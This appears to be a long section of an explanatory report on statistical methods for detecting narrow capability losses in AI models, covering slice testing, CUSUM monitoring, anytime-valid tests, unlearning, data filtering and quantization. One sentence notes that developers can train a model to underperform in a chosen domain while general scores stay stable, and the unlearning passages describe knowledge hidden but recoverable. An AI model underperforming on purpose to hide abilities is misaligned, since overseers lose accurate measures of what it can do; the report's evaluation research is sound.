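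For example, the p-values 0.001, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 combine to about 0.005, whereas Fisher's method gives 0.039. The conversion is symmetric, so a p-value of 0.999 would cancel the one of 0.001. One-sided tests for losses often give p-values near 1 in slices that have improved, so an evaluator would have to cap those p-values.

Partial pooling takes a different approach and adjusts the estimates themselves. It moves each slice's measured change towards the average change over all slices, and moves it further when the slice has few questions:

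adjusted change = w × slice's own change + (1 − w) × average change, with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

τ is the typical spread of true changes between slices, and s is the standard error of the slice's own change. Suppose the average change is a gain of 1 point, τ is 2 points, and one slice of about 40 questions shows a drop of 10 points with a standard error of 5. Then w is 0.14 and the adjusted change is a drop of only half a point.

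Partial pooling, which pulls each slice's estimated change toward the average, is sensible if true changes cluster around that average, since most large drops in small slices are noise. A targeted regression breaks that assumption, and partial pooling would then hide a real ten-point loss in a small slice. A larger slice reduces this problem. With 1,000 questions, the adjusted drop would be 7.8 points. Another safeguard is to use a model that assumes most slices barely change and a few change a lot, so that extreme results shrink less.

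### How evaluators choose the slices

The easiest slices to test are the ones a benchmark already labels, such as subjects or languages. The evaluator can list them before seeing any results, so the number of tests is known. But a capability loss may affect a group of items that doesn't match any of the labels.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write more detailed labels, describing the skill that each question requires. It turns the descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and clusters these repeatedly into a tree that runs from broad skills down to single questions. At each branch, a binomial test checks whether the evaluated model's accuracy is below a chosen level. *EvalTree* reports a branch only if its larger sub-branches also fall below that level, so it does not report "algebra" when the weakness is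 only in "abstract algebra". On one mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry in geometry.

When Zeng and colleagues planted ten weaknesses in artificial results, EvalTree generally recovered them better than two earlier methods. It does not correct for the number of branches it tests, so the user has to account for this when choosing the significance level. EvalTree also looks for weaknesses in a single model. To find regressions between two versions of a model, an evaluator could run McNemar's test at each branch instead.

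A weak branch can also be a sign of bad grading. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found a branch on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of its requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

Automatic slice discovery searches for groups of examples with unusually many errors. SliceLine, published in 2021, checks groups defined by combinations of recorded properties, such as short documents that mention few names. Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, needs no recorded properties. It embeds the examples, groups those that are similar in both content and errors, and finds a phrase to describe each group.

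In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) adapted Domino to compare two versions of the same service. They studied updates to three commercial image taggers and three language models, and had people check and correct the descriptions of the slices. They proposed that providers publish a list of such slices with every update. Google's image tagger improved overall between November 2020 and February 2022, but its accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white photographs fell by 17.7 points, which would have made it worse for a newspaper searching its archive. Its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 points.

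Across the three image taggers, Eyuboglu and colleagues counted 63 slices with significant losses after a Bonferroni correction, 52 of them larger than 5 points. They describe all 63 as accompanying an overall improvement, but one of the taggers, EveryPixel, had become slightly worse overall. The evidence from the language models is much weaker, because none of their losses was statistically significant. An update to GPT-3 improved its answers to 21.2% of questions and worsened its answers to 14%. The largest loss was on basketball, a slice with only 57 questions. Even for the image taggers, the slices explained just 5% to 17% of the variation in how results changed from one example to the next, so the lists were far from complete.

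Later methods reduce the labour or find finer slices:

- *BehaviorBox*. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, compared the probabilities that two language models gave to each word in about 80 million words of text. They found very specific differences, such as the word "were" in "if you were", including between models with nearly identical overall scores. The method needs word probabilities, which a commercial endpoint may not supply.
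- *Active Slice Discovery*. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, chose which errors a person should label next. On several slices of a toxic-comment task, 2% to 10% of the labels were enough for competitive accuracy.
- *CB-SLICE*. *CB-SLICE* (2026) applies to models that first predict human-readable concepts and then an answer. It groups errors by the concepts that the model got wrong.

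### Testing a discovered slice on fresh questions

Suppose performance has not changed on any of the 50 slices, and each slice has 40 questions, which makes the standard error of each measured change about 5 points. The worst-looking slice will then show a drop of about 11 points on average, because it is the lowest of 50. Testing that drop on the same answers would give a p-value of about 0.01, but new questions from the same slice would show no change on average.

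Automatic discovery makes this problem worse, because the software may try thousands of groupings and show the evaluator only the ones it keeps. A Bonferroni correction for the slices Domino returns does not account for the search that found them. Selection can hardly explain a 60-point drop, but smaller drops need to be checked on images that were not used in the search. BehaviorBox finds its slices in the same text it was trained on, and Tjuatja and Neubig present the results as hypotheses to explore with other methods.

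Holding out some of the questions solves this. The evaluator searches the remaining questions for slices that may have regressed, writes down an exact definition of each, and tests those slices on the held-out questions. The correction for multiple comparisons then only has to cover the few slices tested on the held-out questions.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions about long documents, and SliceLine found a group of questions with a 93% error rate. In a separate analysis, they examined 34 properties of the questions. In the first half of the data, 20 of these were associated with a difference in error rate of at least 10 points, but only one stood out from randomly shuffled properties. Questions with many names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the others. In the held-out half, the difference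 was 5 points. The first-half p-value for this property was 0.008 before a Benjamini-Hochberg correction and 0.28 after it, so the correction would also have cast doubt on the difference.

Their procedure, JANUS, sets its threshold with these shuffled properties and then requires a difference of at least 10 points on held-out questions. It worked on a test with a large built-in difficulty, where questions that needed a chain of three lookups had an error rate of 65%, against 7.5% for the rest. But the standard method, Benjamini-Hochberg, looks like the better choice. With the same held-out check, it confirmed exactly the same patterns. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still reported one 8.5% of the time for the long-document questions, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini-Hochberg.

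Splitting the data leaves fewer questions for each stage. In simulations with 80 questions in each half, JANUS confirmed a true 10-point difference only 3.3% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time.

### Spending queries where the answers vary

A user who pays for every query can't afford hundreds of questions in every slice. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) developed MASA, a method that chooses which slice to query next as the test runs. They had compared commercial services for speech, sentiment and facial emotion on the same datasets in 2020 and 2021, and found that accuracy changed by more than 1 point in 12 of 36 cases. IBM's speech service lost 7 points on spoken digits, partly because it began to transcribe "four" as "five".

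MASA estimates how often the service gives each answer for each correct answer. The best number of queries for a slice is proportional to its share of the dataset multiplied by an uncertainty score σ, where

σ² = 1 − sum of the squared shares of each answer

If a service always recognises dogs, σ is zero for pictures of dogs and a couple of queries are enough. Most of the queries should go to a slice like cats if the service picks between two answers at random there, which makes σ² 0.5. Since nobody knows σ in advance, MASA sends two queries to each slice, then repeatedly picks the slice with the most remaining uncertainty, with a bonus for slices it has rarely sampled.

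MASA needed 51% to 94% fewer queries than ordinary random sampling to reach the same accuracy. On one Google speech test, it needed about 1,100 queries instead of 18,500. In a case study of Amazon's sentiment service, 2,000 queries were enough to find that the service had improved on negative reviews and become slightly worse on positive ones.

MASA minimises the total error over all slices, so a slice with 2% of the questions gets few queries even when its answers vary a lot. An evaluator worried about a hidden loss would have to give small slices extra weight, and the method lets the user weight particular kinds of error. MASA was also designed for services that choose from a short list of answers, which excludes most uses of a language model.

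### Adding up small losses with CUSUM

If a user monitors an unchanged service by testing it on fresh data every day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily tests is 79%. A stricter threshold would prevent most of these alarms, but each test would miss small losses because it uses only that day's data.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries the evidence forward. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. For a score that might fall, the rule is:

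S today = max(0, S yesterday + baseline − allowance − today's score)

Suppose a user asks a service 100 questions a day. The score averages 80, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the user wants to detect a loss of 4 points. The usual allowance is half that loss, or 2 points. A score below 78 therefore raises the sum and a score above 78 lowers it, but never below zero. The user sets the alarm at 20. In this series, the service gets worse after day 5:

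| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 82 | 77 | 81 | 79 | 83 | 75 | 77 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 20 |

The alarm comes on day 13, the eighth day of the loss. No single score in the series is low enough to be significant at the 5% level.

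The choice of threshold trades delay against false alarms. A standard approximation for independent, normally distributed scores gives these averages:

| Alarm threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay for a 4-point loss | Delay for an 8-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 16 | 340 days | 8 days | 3 days |
| 20 | 940 days | 10 days | 4 days |

Raising the threshold by 4 points delays the alarm for a 4-point loss by about two days but nearly triples the time between false alarms. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) likewise derives a delay that grows at most linearly with the threshold. A separate test each day, strict enough to give one false alarm in 940 days, would take 52 days on average to detect the 4-point loss. CUSUM is also slow to detect losses smaller than the one it was set up to find. With a threshold of 20, it takes about 38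 days to detect a 2-point loss.

Detectors are comparable only at the same false alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) matches these rates when comparing ways to detect that a language model has started to invent facts. CUSUM raised the alarm 4.5 tokens sooner than a simple threshold on the same score.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared companies that serve the same open models. One company's copy of Llama 3.3 70B was close to the others on knowledge questions but severely degraded on multi-step reasoning. Detecting a selective loss like this requires a separate CUSUM on each slice. Fifty CUSUMs with a threshold of 20 would together give a false alarm about every 19 days. Raising the threshold to about 36 would restore the 940-day interval for a single CUSUM, but the average delay in detecting a 4-point loss would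 rise from 10 days to 18.

These figures assume that one day's noise is unrelated to the next day's. If heavy traffic lowers scores for several days at a time, false alarms will be more frequent than the table implies. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that for language models, looking for a change relative to what past results predict may be more relevant. A safer way to set the threshold is to try several on records from a period without changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for five detectors and keeps the most sensitive setting with an acceptable false alarm rate.

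When another AI model grades the answers, an update to that grader can also look like a regression in the service, a problem that *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses. A simple check is to have the grader regrade a stored set of old answers.

### Tests that can stop at any time

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even on a stable service. That is acceptable if an alarm only leads to a closer look, but a user who plans to accuse a provider in public needs a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. An ordinary p-value does not provide this limit when the evaluator keeps checking it as data come in. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who does this for long enough is certain to reject a true null hypothesis.

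Anytime-valid tests solve this with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The evaluator starts at 1 and multiplies by a new e-value after each observation, as if betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds and reinvesting the winnings. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, the evaluator can raise the alarm when the product reaches 20. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that when the e-values are likelihood ratios, this is the sequential test Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, without its rule for accepting the null hypothesis.

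The comparison of two versions on 200 questions had 18 negative and 6 positive flips. Suppose the evaluator bet in advance that 75% of flips would be negative. Under the null hypothesis the share is 50%, so each negative flip multiplies the product by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and each positive flip by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The final product is 1.5¹⁸ × 0.5⁶, or about 23, which is enough for an alarm. The freedom to stop at any time makes the test less sensitive, because a product of 23 only guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1/23, or 4.3%, while McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.011 for the same flips.

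The freedom to stop early is useful for testing commercial endpoints. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) observes that tests of these endpoints often end early because the budget runs out or the provider withdraws the model, and an e-value remains valid in either case.

Searching many slices takes more flips here too. An evaluator can divide the initial stake equally among 50 slices, but a single slice must then multiply its share by 1,000 to bring the total to 20 on its own. If 75% of its flips are negative, this takes about 53 flips on average, instead of 23 for a slice tested alone. The guarantee holds even if the slices overlap.

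A regression that starts late is also harder to detect, because the bets lose money while the service is stable. After 30 flips with no real change, the product typically falls to about 0.01, and a regression that begins then takes about 56 flips to find. One solution is to spread the stake over many possible starting dates. Zhou and colleagues combined this with bets that adjust to the results so far, and detected more failures than with their other adaptive versions.

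Their method also lets the evaluator choose the next slice based on earlier results. They tried it on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Without being told the categories, the auditing software learned to concentrate on the weak ones. The test checks whether any sufficiently large group falls below a fixed standard, so to detect regressions, an evaluator would have to derive that standard from the old version or bet on flips.

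In simulations with a planted weakness in chemistry, an auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 answers to confirm it. Auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed the faulty model, because their plans rarely exposed the weakness.

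## Experiments that damage one ability on purpose

When researchers deliberately damage one of a model's abilities, they can measure how much of the loss shows up in the aggregate score. Most of them do these experiments to remove dangerous knowledge or make the model cheaper to run, not to study benchmarks, and they report general scores to show how little else has changed.

### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

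Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security for measuring how well unlearning works. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but are not sensitive themselves.

One unlearning method trains a model on texts about dangerous biology and hacking, pushing its internal activations towards those associated with a novice. It also trains the model on Wikipedia articles, penalising any departure from the original activations. Later papers use a variant called RMU, which pushes activations on the dangerous texts in a random direction instead.

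Li and colleagues applied the method to two open models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score 25%. The last five rows come from MMLU, the broad knowledge test.

| Test | Zephyr 7B before | Zephyr 7B after | Yi 34B before | Yi 34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
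| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Zephyr lost 36 points in biosecurity but only 1.5 on MMLU overall. It also lost nearly all its measurable knowledge of virology, which has many harmless uses. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if each counted equally, the loss in virology would lower the overall score by about half a point.

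Li and colleagues conclude that their method preserves general knowledge of biology and computer science. That is fair for Zephyr but overstated for Yi, which lost 15 points in college computer science. Yi also lost 38 points in computer security, more than twice its loss on the cybersecurity questions targeted for unlearning, although its score on those questions started lower.

How far the damage spreads also depends on the subject. When the same researchers removed physics from Zephyr, its physics score fell from 38.8% to 22.2%, but its mathematics score fell by only about one point and its MMLU score by two. Removing law lowered the jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4% and the MMLU score by almost eight points.

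The contrast can be even sharper in newer models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters. Its biosecurity score fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, while its MMLU score stayed at 82.4%.

Jin and colleagues also propose REX, a method for models whose weights are partly divided into blocks called experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. REX adds new experts, trains the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in them, and then deletes them. A light round of RMU then removes remaining hazardous knowledge.

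In Qwen3.5, this lowered the biosecurity score to 32.4% and MMLU to 77.2%. Across the three models tested, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the MMLU loss. Most of the drop in the average therefore came from damage close to the target, which the other 85% of questions diluted.

On a second model, deleting the new experts lowered the biosecurity score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of ordinary experts left it at about 78.9%. The MMLU score was about 82% after either deletion, so it could not be used to distinguish a targeted deletion from a nearly harmless one.

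Anyone who has the deleted experts can also reverse REX. Putting them back into Qwen3.5 raised the biosecurity score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a developer could give the full version to approved users and the reduced one to the public. The two versions would differ by 48 points in biosecurity and 3 on MMLU.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also filter a subject out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. In the final stage of training, a milder filter kept flagged documents that a classifier labeled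 harmless.

| Test | No filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 |
| Biological threats, without options shown | 36.3 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 |

Here the average rose while the score on the targeted knowledge fell by about nine points. Nearly all of the rise came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The filtered model scored seven points higher on it. The MMLU score, which is also in the average, hardly changed.

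The multiple-choice figures come from a reduced set of the WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biosecurity questions, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Shortcuts like this can make a loss look smaller than it is, because a model that has lost the knowledge can still pick the right option.

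O'Brien and colleagues report no degradation of unrelated abilities. They tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with the targeted material. Leaving them out was reasonable for their purpose, but the test could not detect damage like Zephyr's in virology.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) targeted medical ability by filtering single tokens of training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They saw no noticeable loss on the parts of MMLU that cover biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects. On medical text, the model was only as good as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. A model trained with document filtering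 was as good as an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computation.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million parameters. The largest model tested is tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

### Whether the loss lasts

Knowledge that a model has unlearned often comes back. Jin and colleagues trained the altered models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. The table gives biosecurity scores.

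| Model and method | Original | After removal | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, RMU | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2, RMU | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4, RMU | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, REX | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, REX | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4, REX | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

The new training contained no life-science subsets, so it is very unlikely to have retaught Qwen3.5 most of biosecurity. RMU must have left much of the knowledge in the weights but made the model unable to use it. A targeted regression like this could disappear in the next routine update without anyone having noticed or repaired it.

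Li and colleagues had been more hopeful about their original method. Simple classifiers trained on the altered models' activations did only slightly better than chance at picking out the right answers, which they took as a sign that the method had not merely hidden the knowledge. But in a further experiment, fine-tuning a model on cybersecurity text restored its score on the cybersecurity questions. Failing to extract knowledge in one way is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost it.

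Filtering the training data removes an ability more durably than RMU does. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from small models trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to bring them back to the ordinary level. It took 13 million tokens after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. Their own method confines what a model learns about biology to a small set of weights, then sets those weights to zero. Undoing this took 92 million tokens, but the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

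O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A user whose model can search the web might therefore notice little difference, so an evaluator who wants to find such a loss has to test the model without search tools or reference texts.

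### Compression and the cases it harms

Compression is a closer match to accidental losses, because nobody chooses which ability suffers. The first detailed evidence came from image recognition. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories, setting a share of the weights to zero. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested whether each category's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy.

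| Compression | Overall accuracy | Categories that changed differently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% of weights pruned | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.6% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 76.5% | 119 |

Removing 70% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than two points but moved more than a third of the categories away from the average. Some categories gained relative to the average, but the typical relative loss was much larger than the typical gain. The small counts in the table are less meaningful because, at the 5% level that Hooker and colleagues used, chance alone would flag about 50 of 1,000 categories. The 58 flagged for 16-bit weights are therefore little evidence of a real change.

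The images that pruning affected most were already difficult for the unpruned network, which got only 40% of them right. In a study, 85 people judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the measured harm therefore comes from changed answers on images without a good label.

Language models are usually compressed by rounding (quantization). *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) compared five open models with quantized copies of themselves, mostly on long inputs. The table shows the average loss over all tasks and models beside a larger loss within a slice.

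| Format | Average drop, points | Larger drop within a slice, points |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights (GPTQ) | under 1 | 11.1, Llama 3.1 70B on claims about whole books |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 1.8 | 4.7, finding facts in low-resource languages |
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | 2.7 | 3.8, finding facts in major languages other than English |
| 4-bit weights (BNB) | 6.9 | 59, Llama 3.1 70B finding facts in 26 languages |

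In the last three rows, the model must find a fact hidden in a long text or recognise that it is missing. In English, accuracy fell by 2.1 to 4.6 points in the 4-bit formats. In the BNB format, it fell by 14 points in other major languages and by 8.4 in low-resource ones such as Swahili and Tamil. These language figures are averages over five models, and a loss of 59 points in one model would lower such an average by nearly 12. They may mostly reflect the trouble with Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen 2.5 72B, which is similar in size, gained 0.6 points on the same task in the same format.

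Longer inputs made the losses worse. At 128,000 tokens, the average drop across the five models reached 23 points with 4-bit compression. This drop would not show up on a benchmark of short questions.

When Mekala and colleagues asked for short biographies, 29% of the uncompressed Llama 3.1 70B's responses contained no checkable claim, compared with 52% of the BNB-compressed copy's. Their scoring counts such responses as errors, so the compressed model's factual score fell mainly because it stated fewer facts.

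The number of bits is a poor guide to which compressed copy is safe. *OWL* (2025) tested how well models recall passages from world literature across languages, and found that Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 25 points on translated passages with 8-bit weights, while the 4-bit copy had no comparable drop. Mekala and colleagues found that the same model with 8-bit weights lost 11.1 points on book-length texts. The cause could be a fault in how the copy was made or run, such as the software bug that Kübler and colleagues suspected behind the collapse of a 4-bit Llama. A user who relied on the general finding that 8-bit compression is almost harmless would not expect either loss.

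### Hit rates and base rates

These experiments show that a model can lose much of one narrow ability while its average score stays stable. Researchers can also use them to measure a detector's hit rate, the share of planted losses it finds. The TinyChange benchmark evaluates methods for monitoring live services this way.

An evaluator who looked only at Qwen3.5's MMLU total would see no change after RMU. Suppose the evaluator asks the original and RMU versions the same 20 biosecurity questions, and each answer has a 42% chance of changing from right to wrong and a 3% chance of changing from wrong to right. McNemar's test would then detect the loss about 83% of the time.

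That hit rate is too optimistic for ordinary regressions, because it applies when the evaluator already suspects a loss in biosecurity and the planted loss is 39 points. The drop in medicine between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 3.2 points. Developers can also train a model to underperform in a chosen domain while its other scores stay stable.

The average stays stable in these experiments partly by design. Unlearning methods include a term that protects general abilities, and researchers search for settings that keep general scores up. General abilities have no such protection when the damage is accidental, and it may spread more widely. The compression results are a better guide to accidental damage because the methods Mekala and colleagues tested are in common use and do not target any subject.

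Experiments with planted losses cannot measure the base rate, which is how often deployed systems suffer a narrow loss. The base rate determines how far a user should trust an alarm. For a detector with a hit rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 5%, about 81% of alarms are real if one update in five contains a loss of the kind it is designed to detect, but only about 14% are real if one update in a hundred does. Estimating the base rate requires comparing models that companies have released.

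### Traces on unrelated tasks

A narrow change sometimes damages other abilities too, which could alert an evaluator who does not know which subject to test. Results from Jin and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often this happens. They tried nine existing unlearning methods on three models and two subjects, biosecurity and cybersecurity. In 25 of the 54 attempts the model collapsed, meaning that it scored less than half its original result on at least one of four general tests. An evaluator running all four tests would notice this, but one running only MMLU might not. One method took Qwen3.5 from 85.8% to zero on school mathematics problems but lowered its MMLU score by only 3.8 points.

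A developer would discard a collapsed model, so the other 29 attempts matter more. Of these, 12 removed more than half of the targeted knowledge, measured by how far the score exceeded guessing. Two of the general tests have nothing to do with biology or hacking: the school mathematics problems and a test that asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Six of the 12 models lost between 7 and 31 points on at least one of these tests, and the other six lost at most 2.4 points on either.

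So the two tests would have given a clear signal in half of the successful removals. This is a small sample from one laboratory, and the attempts share models and methods, so the true rate could be quite different. The same method can also behave differently across models. RMU left clear traces for both subjects in Gemma 4, only for cybersecurity in Qwen3.5, and for neither in Intern-S2.

REX can also leave traces in general test scores. Jin and colleagues point out that their altered models kept more than 91% of the original score on three of the four general tests. On the fourth, school mathematics, Gemma 4 fell from 71.4% to 53.6% after REX removed cybersecurity ability. By the time the model was ready for release, ordinary further training had brought mathematics back to 69.9%, but most of the cybersecurity loss remained, with a score of 34.0% compared with 50.8% originally.

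Even a clear trace, such as a drop in mathematics, is weak evidence about its cause and does not show whether the damaged subject was biosecurity or something else. It is useful as an easily obtained sign that something has changed and that a wider search is worthwhile.

Traces like these arise because abilities share weights. A fallback that affects only flagged requests does not change the weights, so tests on unrelated tasks cannot detect it.

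## Studies that compare one released version with the next

Researchers who compare released versions do not know in advance what changed, so they have to decide whether a difference in scores reflects lost ability, changed behaviour or noise. The best-known study of this kind, from 2023, is mostly remembered for a result that critics discredited.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. All three had worked on MASA, the method for choosing which slice to query next. The first version of their paper covered four tasks. On visual puzzles both models improved by about two points, and the other results were as follows:

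| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime (500 questions) | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Writing code that runs as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Answering sensitive questions directly (100 questions) | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

The first row, which seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that GPT-4 had got worse, came from a test of 500 numbers that were all prime, so "yes" was always the correct answer. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so a model could not get the answer from the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed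 in the opposite direction.

The March version's written reasoning typically listed the divisors to check, then gave a result without dividing by any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were guessing and that only the default guess had changed. They also argued that models in general get their capabilities from pre-training, the first stage of training, and that later fine-tuning mainly changes their behaviour. That claim is too strong, since Harmon and colleagues measured real forgetting after later training, but the results on the 500 composites strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about prime numbers.

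Chen and colleagues then revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers to the test. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 classified 98.7% of all the numbers as composite.

The 84% score does not rule out that the March version was guessing, even though a model that always gives the same answer would get 50%. The new composites came from the whole range between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composite numbers are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. The match could be a coincidence, but it fits the paper's examples, in which the March version handled multiples of 2 and 5 correctly and failed to divide 4,323 by 3.

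Much of the drop came from the June version ignoring an instruction to reason step by step. Its average response was 4 characters long, down from 638 for the March version. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. The change is a loss for anyone relying on that prompt, but it is weak evidence of lost mathematical ability.

The dispute over code was similar. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version enclosed its programs in the formatting marks that chat windows use to display code, which stopped them from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalised formatting instead of measuring whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose from 10% to 70%. The same answers therefore show either a 42-point loss or an 18-point gain, depending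 on whether the user's software can strip the formatting.

The two sides agreed more than the headlines suggested. Both thought that a change in the model's behaviour can break a product built on it, and neither offered evidence that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 on purpose.

The revision also used better methods. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Asking the same snapshot twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the difference was due to the update. On US medical licensing exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% and 12.2% of its answers changed, so at most 8.2% of answers went from right to wrong and at most 4.0% from wrong to right.

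### Negative flips in ordinary updates

A question that goes from right to wrong after an update does not by itself show that the update damaged anything. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image-recognition network whose training differed only in its random starting point. Both had 78.3% accuracy, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one copy with the other would turn about 5% of the images from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. Even when a far more accurate network replaced AlexNet, an early network, 3% of images went from right to wrong.

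Since accurate models have fewer errors to distribute, Yan and colleagues also defined a relative rate:

relative rate = share of negative flips / (old accuracy × new error rate)

The relative rate divides the share of negative flips by the share expected if the two versions' mistakes were independent. When the researchers trained one design twice, 6.4% of the images were negative flips, a relative rate of 30%. Training the second network to imitate the first, with extra weight on the images that the first got right, cut the negative flips to 2.4% and raised the error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

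*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) extended the measure to text classification, and Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues applied it to language models in *MUSCLE* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 in the same way to choose the most sensible continuation of a scene. Accuracy barely moved, from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the questions were negative flips. Llama 2 failed about one in seven of the questions that Llama 1 had answered correctly.

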